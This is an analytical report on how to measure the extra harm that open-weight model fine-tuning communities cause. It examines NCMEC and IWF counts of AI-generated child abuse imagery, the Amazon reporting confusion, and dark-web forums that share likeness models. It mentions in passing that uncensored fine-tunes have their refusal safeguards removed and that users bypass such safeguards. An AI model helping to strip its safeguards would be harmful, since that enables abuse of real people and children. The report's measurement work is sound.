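# Measuring How Open Model Fine-Tuning Communities Change the Rate of Specific Harms

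## Open weights, fine-tuning and the idea of marginal uplift

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and alter without the developer's oversight. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the model produces from a given input. Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1, which generate text, are open-weight models, and so is the image generator Stable Diffusion. With a hosted service, by contrast, people reach the model only through the operator's website, app or programming interface, where the operator can log requests and refuse them.

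Once weights are public, other people can train the model further, and large online communities do. Much of this work is ordinary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of adapting a model to a minority language and tuning one for legal drafting. But some of it is abusive. Users have made likeness models, which produce images of one identifiable person, and used them to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which here includes synthetic sexual images of real people. Others have generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The text counterpart is the uncensored model, a language model altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), users have fine-tuned "numerous" open-weight models for harmful tasks or to disable safeguards. "Numerous"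 is not a count, and it doesn't show how much of the same abuse would have happened anyway.

### What a release puts into circulation

The base model is the model a developer originally publishes, and a fine-tune is a version someone makes by training it further on chosen data. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while fine-tuning an existing one can be cheap. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a technique from 2021, made it cheaper by leaving the base model's weights unchanged and training a small set of additional numbers. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million. LoRA learns two thin matrices, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, whose product is a full-sized grid of corrections to add to the original. The two matrices hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than the grid. The saving over a whole model can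 be larger, since a user can leave many layers alone. For the language model GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the memory. The result is a small add-on file that is very easy to share but works only with its base model. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that most generative models on the site Hugging Face now use such add-ons.

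A repackaged copy is an existing model that someone else has compressed or converted so that it runs on ordinary computers. The usual method is quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. Repackaged copies account for a lot of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed Hugging Face's download history from 2020 to 2025 and found a new layer of intermediaries between the developers of base models and the people who use them. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the lmstudio-community account, which republishes other developers' models for use on personal computers, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4 percent, compared with 9.6 percent for DeepSeek.

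Hugging Face and Civitai are model hubs, public sites where users upload and download models. Civitai concentrates on image generation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) linked the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees. One modest language model from IBM had 146 descendants across five generations. Eighteen of these, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies, came directly from the base model, and only two of the eighteen had descendants of their own. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most models derived directly from it. The trees are incomplete because they depend on uploaders naming the parent model, and the *Atlas* paper found that fewer than 30 percent of models on the site have a named parent.

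The two properties of a downloaded model that matter most for measuring abuse are that it leaves its developer no usage log and that the developer cannot recall it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that people may run such a model on their own machine, on rented cloud computers or through a company that hosts models, and that by default the developer observes none of this use. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, published with its open-weight models in August 2025, states that after release the company can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models only to researchers who accepted a non-commercial license, but the weights soon leaked. A hub can delist a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual malicious users,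 but anyone who has kept a copy can upload it elsewhere.

That leaves the download count as the nearest thing to usage data, though it is a poor substitute. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that its servers count a download whenever a computer requests one of a set of designated files, even if the request fetches only the file's header. The user's computer sends back no information about what happens next. Longpre and colleagues had to count at most one download per user per day, and for many analyses they ignored models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. Even after this cleaning, they call downloads only a proxy for adoption.

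### Uplift as a difference between two worlds

Marginal uplift is the amount of a harm that occurs because of a release, beyond what would have occurred without it. If H stands for the number of harmful events in a given period, then

uplift = H(release) − H(no release).

Only one of the two terms can be observed. If the developer published the weights, the second term is a counterfactual, and an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without the release. Researchers more often discuss marginal risk, which applies the same subtraction to the probability and severity of possible future harms.

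The size of the uplift depends heavily on which alternative the analyst compares against. Suppose that in an invented country, 1,000 people become targets of fake sexual images in the year after an open image model appears. With no generative AI at all, 200 people would have been targeted using photo-editing software. With hosted services alone, the number would have been 700, and with both hosted services and earlier open models, it would have been 950. The uplift is then 800, 300 or 50. Each figure is correct for a different question, so people who quote one without its baseline will misunderstand each other.

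The example also shows how uplift differs from attribution. Even if investigators established that all 1,000 fakes came from the new model, its uplift on the last baseline would still be 50, because 950 of the targets would have suffered the same harm by other means. Counts can also understate harm. If a release draws people away from hosted services, those services will log less abuse, and a count taken only from their logs will show a decline even though victims are no better off.

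In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues list the baselines that AI developers use, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They worry about the last, because a developer that measures itself against what is already available can find a small increase acceptable every time, and the increases accumulate. If ten successive releases each increase a harm by 5 percent over the release before, the total increase is 63 percent. Open models face this problem because each becomes part of the baseline for the next. For example, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss, compares the model with open-weight models already in circulation.

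The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. A developer that withholds its weights may therefore only postpone a harm until someone else publishes an equivalent model, and in that case the uplift of the release is the harm done in the interval. For fine-tuning communities, the uplift also depends on the comparison chosen. Researchers can compare the actual world with one that lacks the base model, or with one where the base model is public but nobody hosts the fine-tunes derived from it. The second comparison isolates what the community adds, so it is the relevant one for a rule aimed at a hub.

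### From upload to victim

A model file on a hub can lead to harm through a chain of events. Someone uploads the model, other people download it, some of them generate abusive material, some of those people distribute it, and sometimes someone reports it. The victim may become involved at any point or may never learn of it.

| Link | What a record can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | That a model with a certain purpose exists | Whether anyone used it |
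| Download | Requests for the file | Who made them, and how many outputs followed, if any |
| Generation | Prompts and outputs, if a hosted service keeps logs | Everything that happens on private computers |
| Distribution | Material posted where outsiders can look | Private sharing, and which model made the material |
| Report | A notice to a platform, hotline or police force | Cases that nobody noticed or reported |
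| Victim | People who come forward or whom investigators identify | People who do not know that an image exists |

Most datasets cover one link in the chain. To estimate the others, an analyst has to assume a ratio between them, and the range of plausible ratios is enormous. A thousand downloads of a likeness model could all come from curious visitors who never made an image, or could include a single user who made ten thousand. Labels can also mislead. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data has "nsfw" in its name, the usual internet tag for sexual content, but it detects explicit images, presumably so that sites can filter them. A keyword count of uploads would have misclassified it.

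A record from a single link can also mislead when there is displacement, meaning that an activity moves to another tool or site after one closes or adds restrictions. The count at a closed site falls to zero whether the abuse stopped or moved elsewhere.

### Records, detection and harm

For the later links, where the data consist of reports, one identity does much of the work:

R = d × H

R is the number of cases in a record, H is the number that actually occurred, and d is the detection rate, the share of actual cases that appear in the record. Criminologists have dealt with the gap between recorded and actual cases for decades. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) defines the reporting rate of a crime as the same ratio, R divided by H, and notes that it combines two events, someone telling the police about the crime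 and the police entering it in their database.

Burglary in Charlotte, North Carolina, shows how much the detection rate can matter. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (Brame, Turner and Paternoster, 2012) reports that burglaries recorded by the police fell 13 percent, from 7,305 in 2010 to 6,352 in 2011. Over the same period, the share of burglarized households in a national survey that said they had told the police fell from 58.8 percent to 52.0 percent. If those national shares held in Charlotte, the true totals were about 12,400 and 12,200, and burglary in the city hardly changed. The survey's margin of error, around 3.5 points either way, is wide enough that burglary could have fallen or risen. The local newspaper reported a 7.1 percent drop in crime overall, which the police chief credited largely to his officers' vigilance.

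This invented example is closer to the subject. In one year, users of a social network post 10,000 synthetic sexual images of real people, and a hotline receives reports of 500, so d is 5 percent. The next year, the network installs better scanning software. Users again post 10,000 images, but the hotline receives 1,000 reports. Reports have doubled, but harm has not changed. The hotline would also have received 1,000 reports if users had posted 20,000 images under the old software, or 5,000 under software that caught a fifth of them, so the report count alone cannot show whether harm rose, fell or stayed the same.

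The identity still sets some limits, because d cannot exceed 1. A record free of duplicates and errors therefore gives a minimum for the harm. The same bound on d limits how much growth in reports better detection can explain. If the hotline initially caught 5 percent of cases, better detection alone could multiply its reports by at most twenty, so a larger increase would mean that harm had also grown. But this argument requires the starting value of d, which is usually unknown.

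Reports do contain duplicates and errors. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns in its *Questions and Answers* on side-effect reports that the same event can be reported twice, that publicity influences whether people report, and that nobody needs to prove the drug caused the event. It concludes that the reports cannot be used to calculate the incidence of a side effect. The same problems affect reports of AI-generated imagery, and publicity is a particular problem there. A widely reported model release may lead people to recognize and report fakes that they would once have ignored, in which case the release raises d while possibly also raising H.

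Crime statisticians can check police figures against a survey of the population. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation explains in its *OSR statement on statistics from the Crime Survey for England and Wales* that police figures depend on recording practices, policing priorities and the public's willingness to report, whereas the survey captures crimes whether or not the police heard of them. Surveys capture only some of the abuse at issue here, because people cannot tell an interviewer about images they have never seen. Statisticians have other methods for combining several partial records, but each relies on its own assumptions.

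A rate divides a count of events by something else, and its meaning depends on the divisor. The number of harmful models per thousand uploads describes the makeup of a hub. The number of abusive outputs per million generations describes how well a hosted service's filters work, and only the operator can calculate it. The number of victims per 100,000 people per year describes the danger to the public, which is the rate relevant to uplift. These rates can move in opposite directions. Hugging Face grew from about 1.5 million models to 1.86 million between two studies published in March and August 2025. If it had hosted a constant 5,000 abusive models (an invented number), their share would have fallen by about a fifth without benefiting anyone.

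### The 2024 framework and the argument over missing evidence

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues published the most influential attempt to make this debate more rigorous, a six-step framework borrowed from threat modeling in computer security. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, and describes the defenses that exist without them. The analyst then gives evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the analysis.

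They worked through two examples, judging the marginal risk "considerable" for NCII and low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. Individuals and online groups make NCII of public figures or people they know. People had used Photoshop for this for years, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had generated more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Defenses existed, including a nonprofit that coordinates takedowns across platforms. But open models let people fine-tune on a specific person and share the result with others who lacked technical skill, and users could easily bypass the safeguards. Defense looked hard because many of the models run on a laptop or phone and will stay in circulation whatever developers do next, although the researchers thought a crackdown on models tailored for NCII was feasible and warranted. They judged the risk from vulnerability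 discovery low because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. That judgment was about the models of early 2024 and should not be applied to those of 2026.

Even the stronger of these findings rests on documented incidents and a persuasive account of why the new tools are easier to use. It includes no estimate of H(no release), so it is not a measurement. The framework also has other limits, which the paper acknowledges. It does not weigh risks against the benefits of openness, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release a model, and it covers only dangers that someone has already identified.

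Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The exception was a 2023 study of CSAM by Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff. A paper on biological weapons became the standard example of this problem. It reported that an open language model could supply information about dangerous pathogens, but it did not test what people could find with an ordinary web search. Later studies by RAND and OpenAI made that comparison and found no significant advantage for participants with a language model, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the framework. Those studies also tested models that are now long out of date. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, reviewed the evidence in the same period and found it insufficient either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out permanently.

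That survey of the evidence is now dated, but the complaint behind it still applies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the counterfactual risk of open models, compared with closed ones, as unclear. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) notes that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with baselines.

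Some have argued for waiting when evidence is thin. The venture investor Martin Casado wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that the available evidence is skewed, because researchers study what is easy to measure and what has happened before, and companies disclose selectively. It notes that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise argues that the absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse does not prove that open weights are safe.

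The strength of this reply depends on the detection rate. Suppose that 50 serious incidents have occurred and that each had an independent 1 percent chance of being traced to an open model and entering a public record. The chance that the record is empty is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, so an empty record would be very weak evidence that fewer had occurred. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the figure drops to about half a percent, and an empty record would be strong evidence that far fewer than 50 incidents had occurred. The reply is therefore right for rare or hidden harms. It is weaker for frequent and visible harms such as NCII, where records are plentiful and the dispute is about how to interpret them. The reply also doesn't show that a great deal of harm has occurred, because a low detection rate is equally compatible with little harm and with a great deal.

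Casper and colleagues propose that regulators begin with rules meant to help people identify and study the risks. If these rules work, they will raise d, and recorded incidents may at first jump without any change in harm.

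## Two official counts of AI-generated child abuse imagery

Official records of CSAM are fuller than those of sexual fakes of adults, because US companies must report CSAM once they become aware of it and hotlines in many countries search for it. Two organizations publish yearly figures on AI-generated CSAM. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit established by Congress, runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports from companies and the public. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, employs analysts who look for abuse imagery online and assess it against UK law. For 2025, NCMEC counted 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, and the IWF counted about 8,000 AI-generated images and videos. The figures are far apart because they count different things, and most of the reports NCMEC counted have nothing to do with AI-generated images.

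### One checkbox and 1.5 million reports

NCMEC began tracking AI-related reports in January 2023. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, a more than 300-fold increase in two years.

Companies tick the reporting form's "Generative AI" checkbox for very different reasons, which Riana Pfefferkorn described in a January 2026 open letter, *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. She had interviewed NCMEC and AI companies for a 2025 study of AI-generated CSAM. A user may have generated an abusive image, typed a request for one, or uploaded an existing abuse photograph as part of a prompt. Or the company may have found such photographs in data it was collecting to train a model. The form's technical documentation defines the checkbox more narrowly, to mean that the company believes the file contains AI-generated content. Companies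 can explain what they mean in a free-text field, but the field is optional and many reports are automated.

In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year. A reprint in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025), attributes 380,000 "incidents of AI-generated child sexual abuse material" to Amazon. In September, NCMEC published its own figures in *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025), which gave 6,835 AI-related reports for the first half of 2024 and 440,419 for the same period of 2025, with no breakdown. The NCMEC official in charge of the work said the statistics represented "children experiencing unthinkable harm." A press release for a US Senate bill then cited the newspaper article as evidence that AI-generated material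 had proliferated.

Bloomberg corrected the story in January 2026 by asking Amazon what it had reported. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a reprint of that investigation, quotes a company spokesperson as saying that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material. Before training its models on data from outside sources, Amazon had scanned the files for matches with a database of known abuse imagery. These scans produced about 99.97 percent of the reports. Pfefferkorn published her letter the same day and calculated that at least 78 percent of the AI-related reports from the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated imagery. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* brought the correction to a wider audience. For the full year, NCMEC attributes 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports to Amazon AI Services, the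 channel Amazon uses to report these findings.

Many of the 1.1 million reports may not concern abuse imagery. Amazon's scan used hashing, which reduces each file to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known material. A threshold sets how close a match must be, and loosening it finds more altered copies but also flags innocent pictures. Amazon said that it deliberately used an over-inclusive threshold and that this produced a high percentage of false positives. In a hypothetical collection of two billion images, a scan that wrongly matched one image in 2,000 would generate a million reports even if it found no abuse images.

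NCMEC and Amazon disagree about who is responsible for the confusion. Fallon McNulty, who directs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports contained almost no information about where the material came from, and that her team had told the company investigators could do nothing with them. Amazon replied in a statement to Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC of this in 2024, when it set up the channel. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports had included neither the files nor their hashes, and that it had learned of the false positives only the week before. It also said it was rebuilding its reporting system to allow more specific categories, but that any form would depend on what companies chose to enter.

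Pfefferkorn blamed both Amazon and NCMEC. Amazon had sent a vast number of useless reports and could have prevented the misreading with one sentence of explanation. But NCMEC designed the form, and its staff had told her a year earlier that companies used the checkbox inconsistently. Her criticism of NCMEC seems fair, since it then published a 64-fold increase without warning about what the total contained.

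This was a worse problem for measuring harm than an uncertain detection rate. The identity R = d × H assumes that each entry in the record is a case of the harm in question, and here more than a million entries were not. Those entries don't establish a minimum amount of AI-generated CSAM or indicate whether it is growing.

### The reports that did not come from Amazon

Subtracting Amazon's 1.1 million from the total leaves about 400,000 reports, which NCMEC has since divided into categories.

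| NCMEC's description, shortened | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Known or suspected CSAM that other companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | more than 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and typing a prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users running a CSAM file through an AI tool without a prompt | more than 145,000 |
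| Other uses, such as abusive chats | more than 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to classify | more than 133,000 |

The categories add up to 330,000, about 70,000 less than the subtraction gives. Rounding can explain the gap. If the total was exactly 1.5 million and Amazon's share was 1.17 million, which is also "more than 1.1 million," then 330,000 remain.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* combines the table's figures into a total of more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM. The total is the sum of 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000, and the largest category, which makes up four fifths of it, is the hardest to interpret. *Generative AI (GAI)* describes users in this category as using AI to "engage or alter" a CSAM file, while NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) uses the phrase "alter or manipulate." Without a prompt,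 it is difficult to know what the user wanted or whether the tool produced anything. These users possessed abuse imagery, which is serious in itself, but that imagery may have existed long before the AI tool.

In NCMEC's breakdown, only the 7,000 reports in the second row clearly involve someone who generated or possessed AI-made material. They are about 4 percent of the 182,000 and half a percent of the 1.5 million. The true number is probably higher, because some attempts will have succeeded and some of the 133,000 unclassified reports will belong in this row too. It could be as high as about 318,000, if every report outside the training-data row involved a finished AI image. These figures count reports, and one report can concern a single image or many.

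The breakdown also undermines some of what people said when correcting the original error. McNulty told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon had come in "really, really small volumes," and the article also says that other companies made only "a handful" of reports about training data. NCMEC later put the first figure at about 400,000 and the second at about 12,000. Pfefferkorn, working from what was public in January, concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were very low in volume and had never increased massively. The AI-related reports from outside Amazon made up only about 2 percent of the 21.3 million reports the CyberTipline received in 2025, but they were five or six times the entire AI-related count for 2024, so reporting did increase even without Amazon.

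Even that growth rate is unreliable, because Amazon's scans may have inflated the 2024 figure too. Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year, according to Pfefferkorn. If all of them carried the AI mark, they made up 46 percent of the 67,000. Reports from everyone else would then have risen from about 36,000 in 2024 to between 330,000 and 400,000 in 2025, a nine- to elevenfold increase. Removing Amazon's reports from only the 2025 figure would give roughly half that growth.

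NCMEC has a better measure of AI-generated imagery, because its staff look at files and label them. Between January 2023 and December 2025, they labeled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, about 14 times as many as the companies that submitted the files. Companies marked just over 11,000, although the reporting form has let them do so since October 2023. An AI-generated image posted on a social network usually reaches NCMEC looking like any other abuse image, and it is counted as AI-generated only if an employee recognizes it. Companies submitted 61.8 million files in 2025 alone.

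NCMEC knows of more than 275 children whom investigators have identified as direct victims of AI-generated CSAM. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life. The figure is a minimum, and because it depends on investigators identifying victims, it is a poor guide to the total.

### Why hosted services fill the record

US law requires a company to report CSAM that it becomes aware of on its servers. A hosted AI service can find such material in its users' uploads and requests, but nobody files a report when someone generates an image with an open-weight model at home.

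A single hosted service can change the official counts quickly. OpenAI filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a Wired article from December 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026, up another 69 percent. The eightyfold increase between 2024 and 2025 could come from more users, new features, better detection or a broader policy on what to report, and the totals do not separate these. OpenAI also says that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that it sends supplementary reports in serious cases. Its 75,027 reports covered 74,559 pieces of content, some of which it counted more than once.

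If the New York Times total for the first half of 2025 is right, OpenAI filed about 70 percent of the AI-related reports that did not come from Amazon. Subtracting Amazon's reports from NCMEC's lower total of 440,419 leaves only about 60,000, which is fewer than OpenAI alone filed. Some of OpenAI's reports may not have carried the AI mark, or NCMEC may have removed duplicates between July and September. Either way, one company's reporting habits can largely determine the count that remains after Amazon's reports are excluded.

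A company may file many reports because it searches diligently for abuse. John Shehan of NCMEC told the New York Times that the companies with the most reports are typically the ones that search hardest. More than 2,000 companies have registered to use the CyberTipline, but in 2025 just over 300 filed any reports, and five of them accounted for more than 75 percent of the total. Ranking AI products by their report counts would put companies that look for abuse at a disadvantage to those that don't.

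Open-weight models can appear in NCMEC's data when a company hosts them. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, gives customers access to AI models and automatically rejects and reports uploads that match known CSAM. Otherwise, imagery made with an open-weight model reaches NCMEC only after someone shares it on a platform that detects it, and by then there is usually no visible link to the model.

The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose that 10,000 people make abusive images in a year, 8,000 of them with open-weight models at home and 2,000 through hosted services. If the services report half of their offenders, and one in a hundred of the local offenders is identified as an AI case, the record will contain 1,000 hosted cases and 80 local ones. Hosted services then account for 93 percent of the recorded cases but only 20 percent of the offenders. Now suppose that a better open model appears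 and 1,000 people switch to it from hosted services. The record drops from 1,080 cases to 590, although just as many people are making the images as before. These numbers are invented, but the error will be in the same direction as long as hosted services detect a larger share of their abuse than outsiders detect of local use.

Changes in the law can also change the count. The REPORT Act of 2024 required US companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, in addition to the CSAM they already had to report. Platforms filed 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC calls this a direct result of the act and says it is beginning to see a more realistic picture of trafficking, which amounts to saying that d rose. AI-generated CSAM was already covered, but the act also raised the maximum fines for deliberately failing to report, which gives cautious companies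 a reason to send in doubtful cases.

In Europe, the law may instead reduce the number of reports. The IWF warned in March 2026 that the EU protections allowing companies to scan voluntarily for CSAM were about to expire. BRF's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* reported that in October the IWF was still urging the EU to give companies lasting legal certainty. About 77 percent of CyberTipline reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States, so if companies scan less in Europe, the American total could fall while the abuse continues.

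### What the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts found

The IWF's count avoids the worst of NCMEC's problem because an analyst has assessed every image in it. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, analysts recorded 449,298 images as CSAM in 2025 and identified 4,586 of them, or 1 percent, as AI-generated. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports another 3,443 AI-generated videos, up from 13 the year before. Together these make 8,029 items, which the charity's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports as a 14 percent increase on 2024.

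The increase came entirely from videos. AI-generated still images in the IWF's record fell by about 35 percent in 2025, a year in which the organization reported record levels of AI-generated abuse. If 8,029 is 14 percent more than the 2024 total, that total was about 7,043, and subtracting the 13 videos leaves 7,030 stills. Two other IWF figures give results within 1 percent of that. The charity's report on 2024, *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, counts 7,063 realistic images and videos, which implies 7,050 stills. The IWF's combined total of 15,036 for the two years implies 7,007 items in 2024, including 6,994 stills.

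| Realistic AI-generated material in the IWF's record | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that contained any | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Images and videos | 7,063 | 8,029 | up 14% |
| Still images | about 7,050 | 4,586 | down 35% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265 times as many |

A campaigner could quote the IWF accurately using any row of this table, but some outlets have mixed the rows up. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* gives a figure of more than 8,000 "reports" for the first half of 2025, but the IWF found about 8,000 images and videos, in 491 reports, in all of 2025.

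The 14 percent also depends on a legal boundary. UK law treats an AI image as equivalent to a photograph if it looks like one, and the IWF records cartoons and other non-photographic images separately as "prohibited" material. Analysts counted 581 prohibited AI items in 2024 and 82 in 2025. With those included, the total rose 6 percent, from 7,644 to 8,111. As generators improve, some people who would once have produced a crude image may now produce a realistic one, so the realistic category can grow even if nobody makes more images.

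Analysts told the IWF that the counts of images and videos may have diverged because people who make this material switched to videos as open-source video generators became available, although the IWF does not record this systematically. If the analysts are right, part of the fall in images was a shift to video. The shift would also have raised the harm per item, because 65 percent of the AI-generated videos in 2025 fell into the most severe of the three legal categories, while 64 percent of the images fell into the least severe.

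A change in search effort could have produced some of this pattern. The IWF says its video total depends partly on where its analysts search proactively and partly on what the public reports. Finding one site that specializes in video could add hundreds of items in a week. Separating this effect from real growth would require knowing how many hours analysts spent on each kind of site, or searching a fixed sample of sites every year.

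Large sets from a single maker also make the yearly total of items unstable. A report usually concerns one web address, which may hold many images, and the IWF notes that some creators generate large sets depicting the same child. The average report contained about 37 AI-generated items in 2024 and 16 in 2025. The yearly total rose by roughly 1,000 items, the equivalent of fewer than 30 average reports from 2024, so a few prolific makers could have determined whether it rose or fell. The number of reports is less sensitive to large sets, and it rose much faster. It is probably the better guide to how widely the material had spread across the sites analysts saw, though it also rises when analysts search harder.

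The difficulty of recognizing AI-generated images may be the most serious problem for measuring the trend in still images. In its report on 2024, the IWF said that analysts recorded an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggested this, and that the true number could be higher. Analysts used to look for an overly polished appearance, but in 2025 they found that many AI-generated images were grainy, badly lit and ordinary. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) adds that experts can identify some images as synthetic only because they know the victim and that the depicted event never happened. Press coverage such as Euronews's *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026) mentioned both this difficulty and the 14 percent rise but did not connect them.

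Because AI-generated images are such a small part of the record, a low error rate is enough to reverse the trend. The IWF classed 444,712 images in 2025 as not AI-generated. If one in 180 of these was synthetic, analysts missed about 2,470, enough to cancel the entire fall since 2024. If one in 100 was synthetic, the true number for 2025 was nearly double the published one. Analysts will have missed some in 2024 too, so the comparison depends on how much harder AI-generated images became to identify between the two years, which the IWF does not estimate. The recorded 35 percent fall is therefore weak evidence that people made or shared fewer AI-generated images.

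### Early 2026 and the children's own reports

The number of still images rose again in 2026. The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM in the first six months. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), from the Bangladeshi outlet bdnews24, reported this as 40 percent more than in all of 2025. That comparison uses a 2025 figure of 4,512, which appears in Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The IWF's annual data gives 4,586 for 2025, which makes the increase 38 percent.

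That difference is trivial, but the choice of baseline year matters. 2025 was a low year for stills, so its total was easier to exceed, and the 6,310 images found in the first half of 2026 are fewer than the roughly 7,000 found in 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 12,600, which is 2.8 times the 2025 figure but 1.8 times the 2024 figure. The half-year number also excludes videos. Analysts found 1,286 videos in the first half of 2025, according to the IWF (2025), which means they found another 2,157 in the second half. The October announcement does not show whether that growth continued.

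A separate count comes from victims' own reports to Report Remove, a UK service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. People under 18 can use it to report sexual images of themselves and have them blocked, and since 2025 they have been able to say if they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 397 reports with at least some suspected fake imagery in all of 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026. Analysts confirmed that the imagery met the legal threshold for CSAM in 221 of the 2025 reports and 268 of the 2026 reports.

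At that pace, the yearly number would slightly more than double. These reports are valuable because each comes from a child who knows about an image and wants it removed, so the count doesn't depend on a company's scanning policy or an analyst's choice of websites. But the label "fake" is based on the child's belief, and it covers conventional photo editing as well as AI. The option was also new in 2025, so some of the increase may come from children learning that it exists. The count omits children who have never seen the image, and those who have seen it but are too frightened to tell anyone.

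Report Remove also does not identify the tool used to make an image. An image that a classmate made with a commercial app would appear in the same column as one that a stranger made with a likeness model they had trained on the child's photographs.

### Traces of open weights

Neither organization publishes a count by model, so the best evidence about open weights in these sources comes from the IWF's analysts. *Harm without limits* calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate CSAM. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models to download. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, and others those of child actors or influencers. Some discussions about sharing models had drawn tens of thousands of views. Analysts also saw offenders warning one another against cloud-based services, whose operators could trace users, and some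 forums banned members who tried to use them.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning communities exist and supply abusive models. It doesn't establish how much of all AI-generated CSAM comes from open weights, because the analysts observed dark-web forums, whose users care more than most about anonymity and would therefore prefer local models. NCMEC's CyberTipline record has the opposite bias, since it largely covers people careless enough to upload abuse imagery to a company that checks for it. Someone looking only at the forums would conclude that offenders avoid hosted services, while the CyberTipline would suggest constant use, and both findings can be accurate for the different people they cover.

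The figure of 202 models also counts only uploads found at one site on one occasion. The IWF expects the true number to be much larger, because offenders also exchange models in private and over encrypted networks. That is plausible, but the IWF gives no estimate, and the number of uncounted models could be a few times the number counted or a hundred times.

A case can also involve both open weights and a hosted service. In 2025, the IWF found subscription sites that offered customers a choice of models of different children, some clearly based on known victims. A customer of such a site uses a fine-tune without downloading it, and the operator has no intention of filing reports. A database that recorded only whether an offender had used a website would classify this case as hosted, even if the fine-tune came from an open-weight community. To attribute it correctly, an investigator would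 need to know which base model the operator had started from. File metadata sometimes includes this information, but the IWF says it is often missing.

Better attribution would still not show what would have happened without open models. The forums' distrust of hosted services suggests that, for their members, these services were not an equally available alternative. Without open models, some members would probably have produced less AI-generated material, or gone back to collecting and trading photographs. This supports a positive uplift from open image models as a group, but much less from any particular release, because members can keep using the older models they already have.

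## Models of real people on Civitai and the release of Flux

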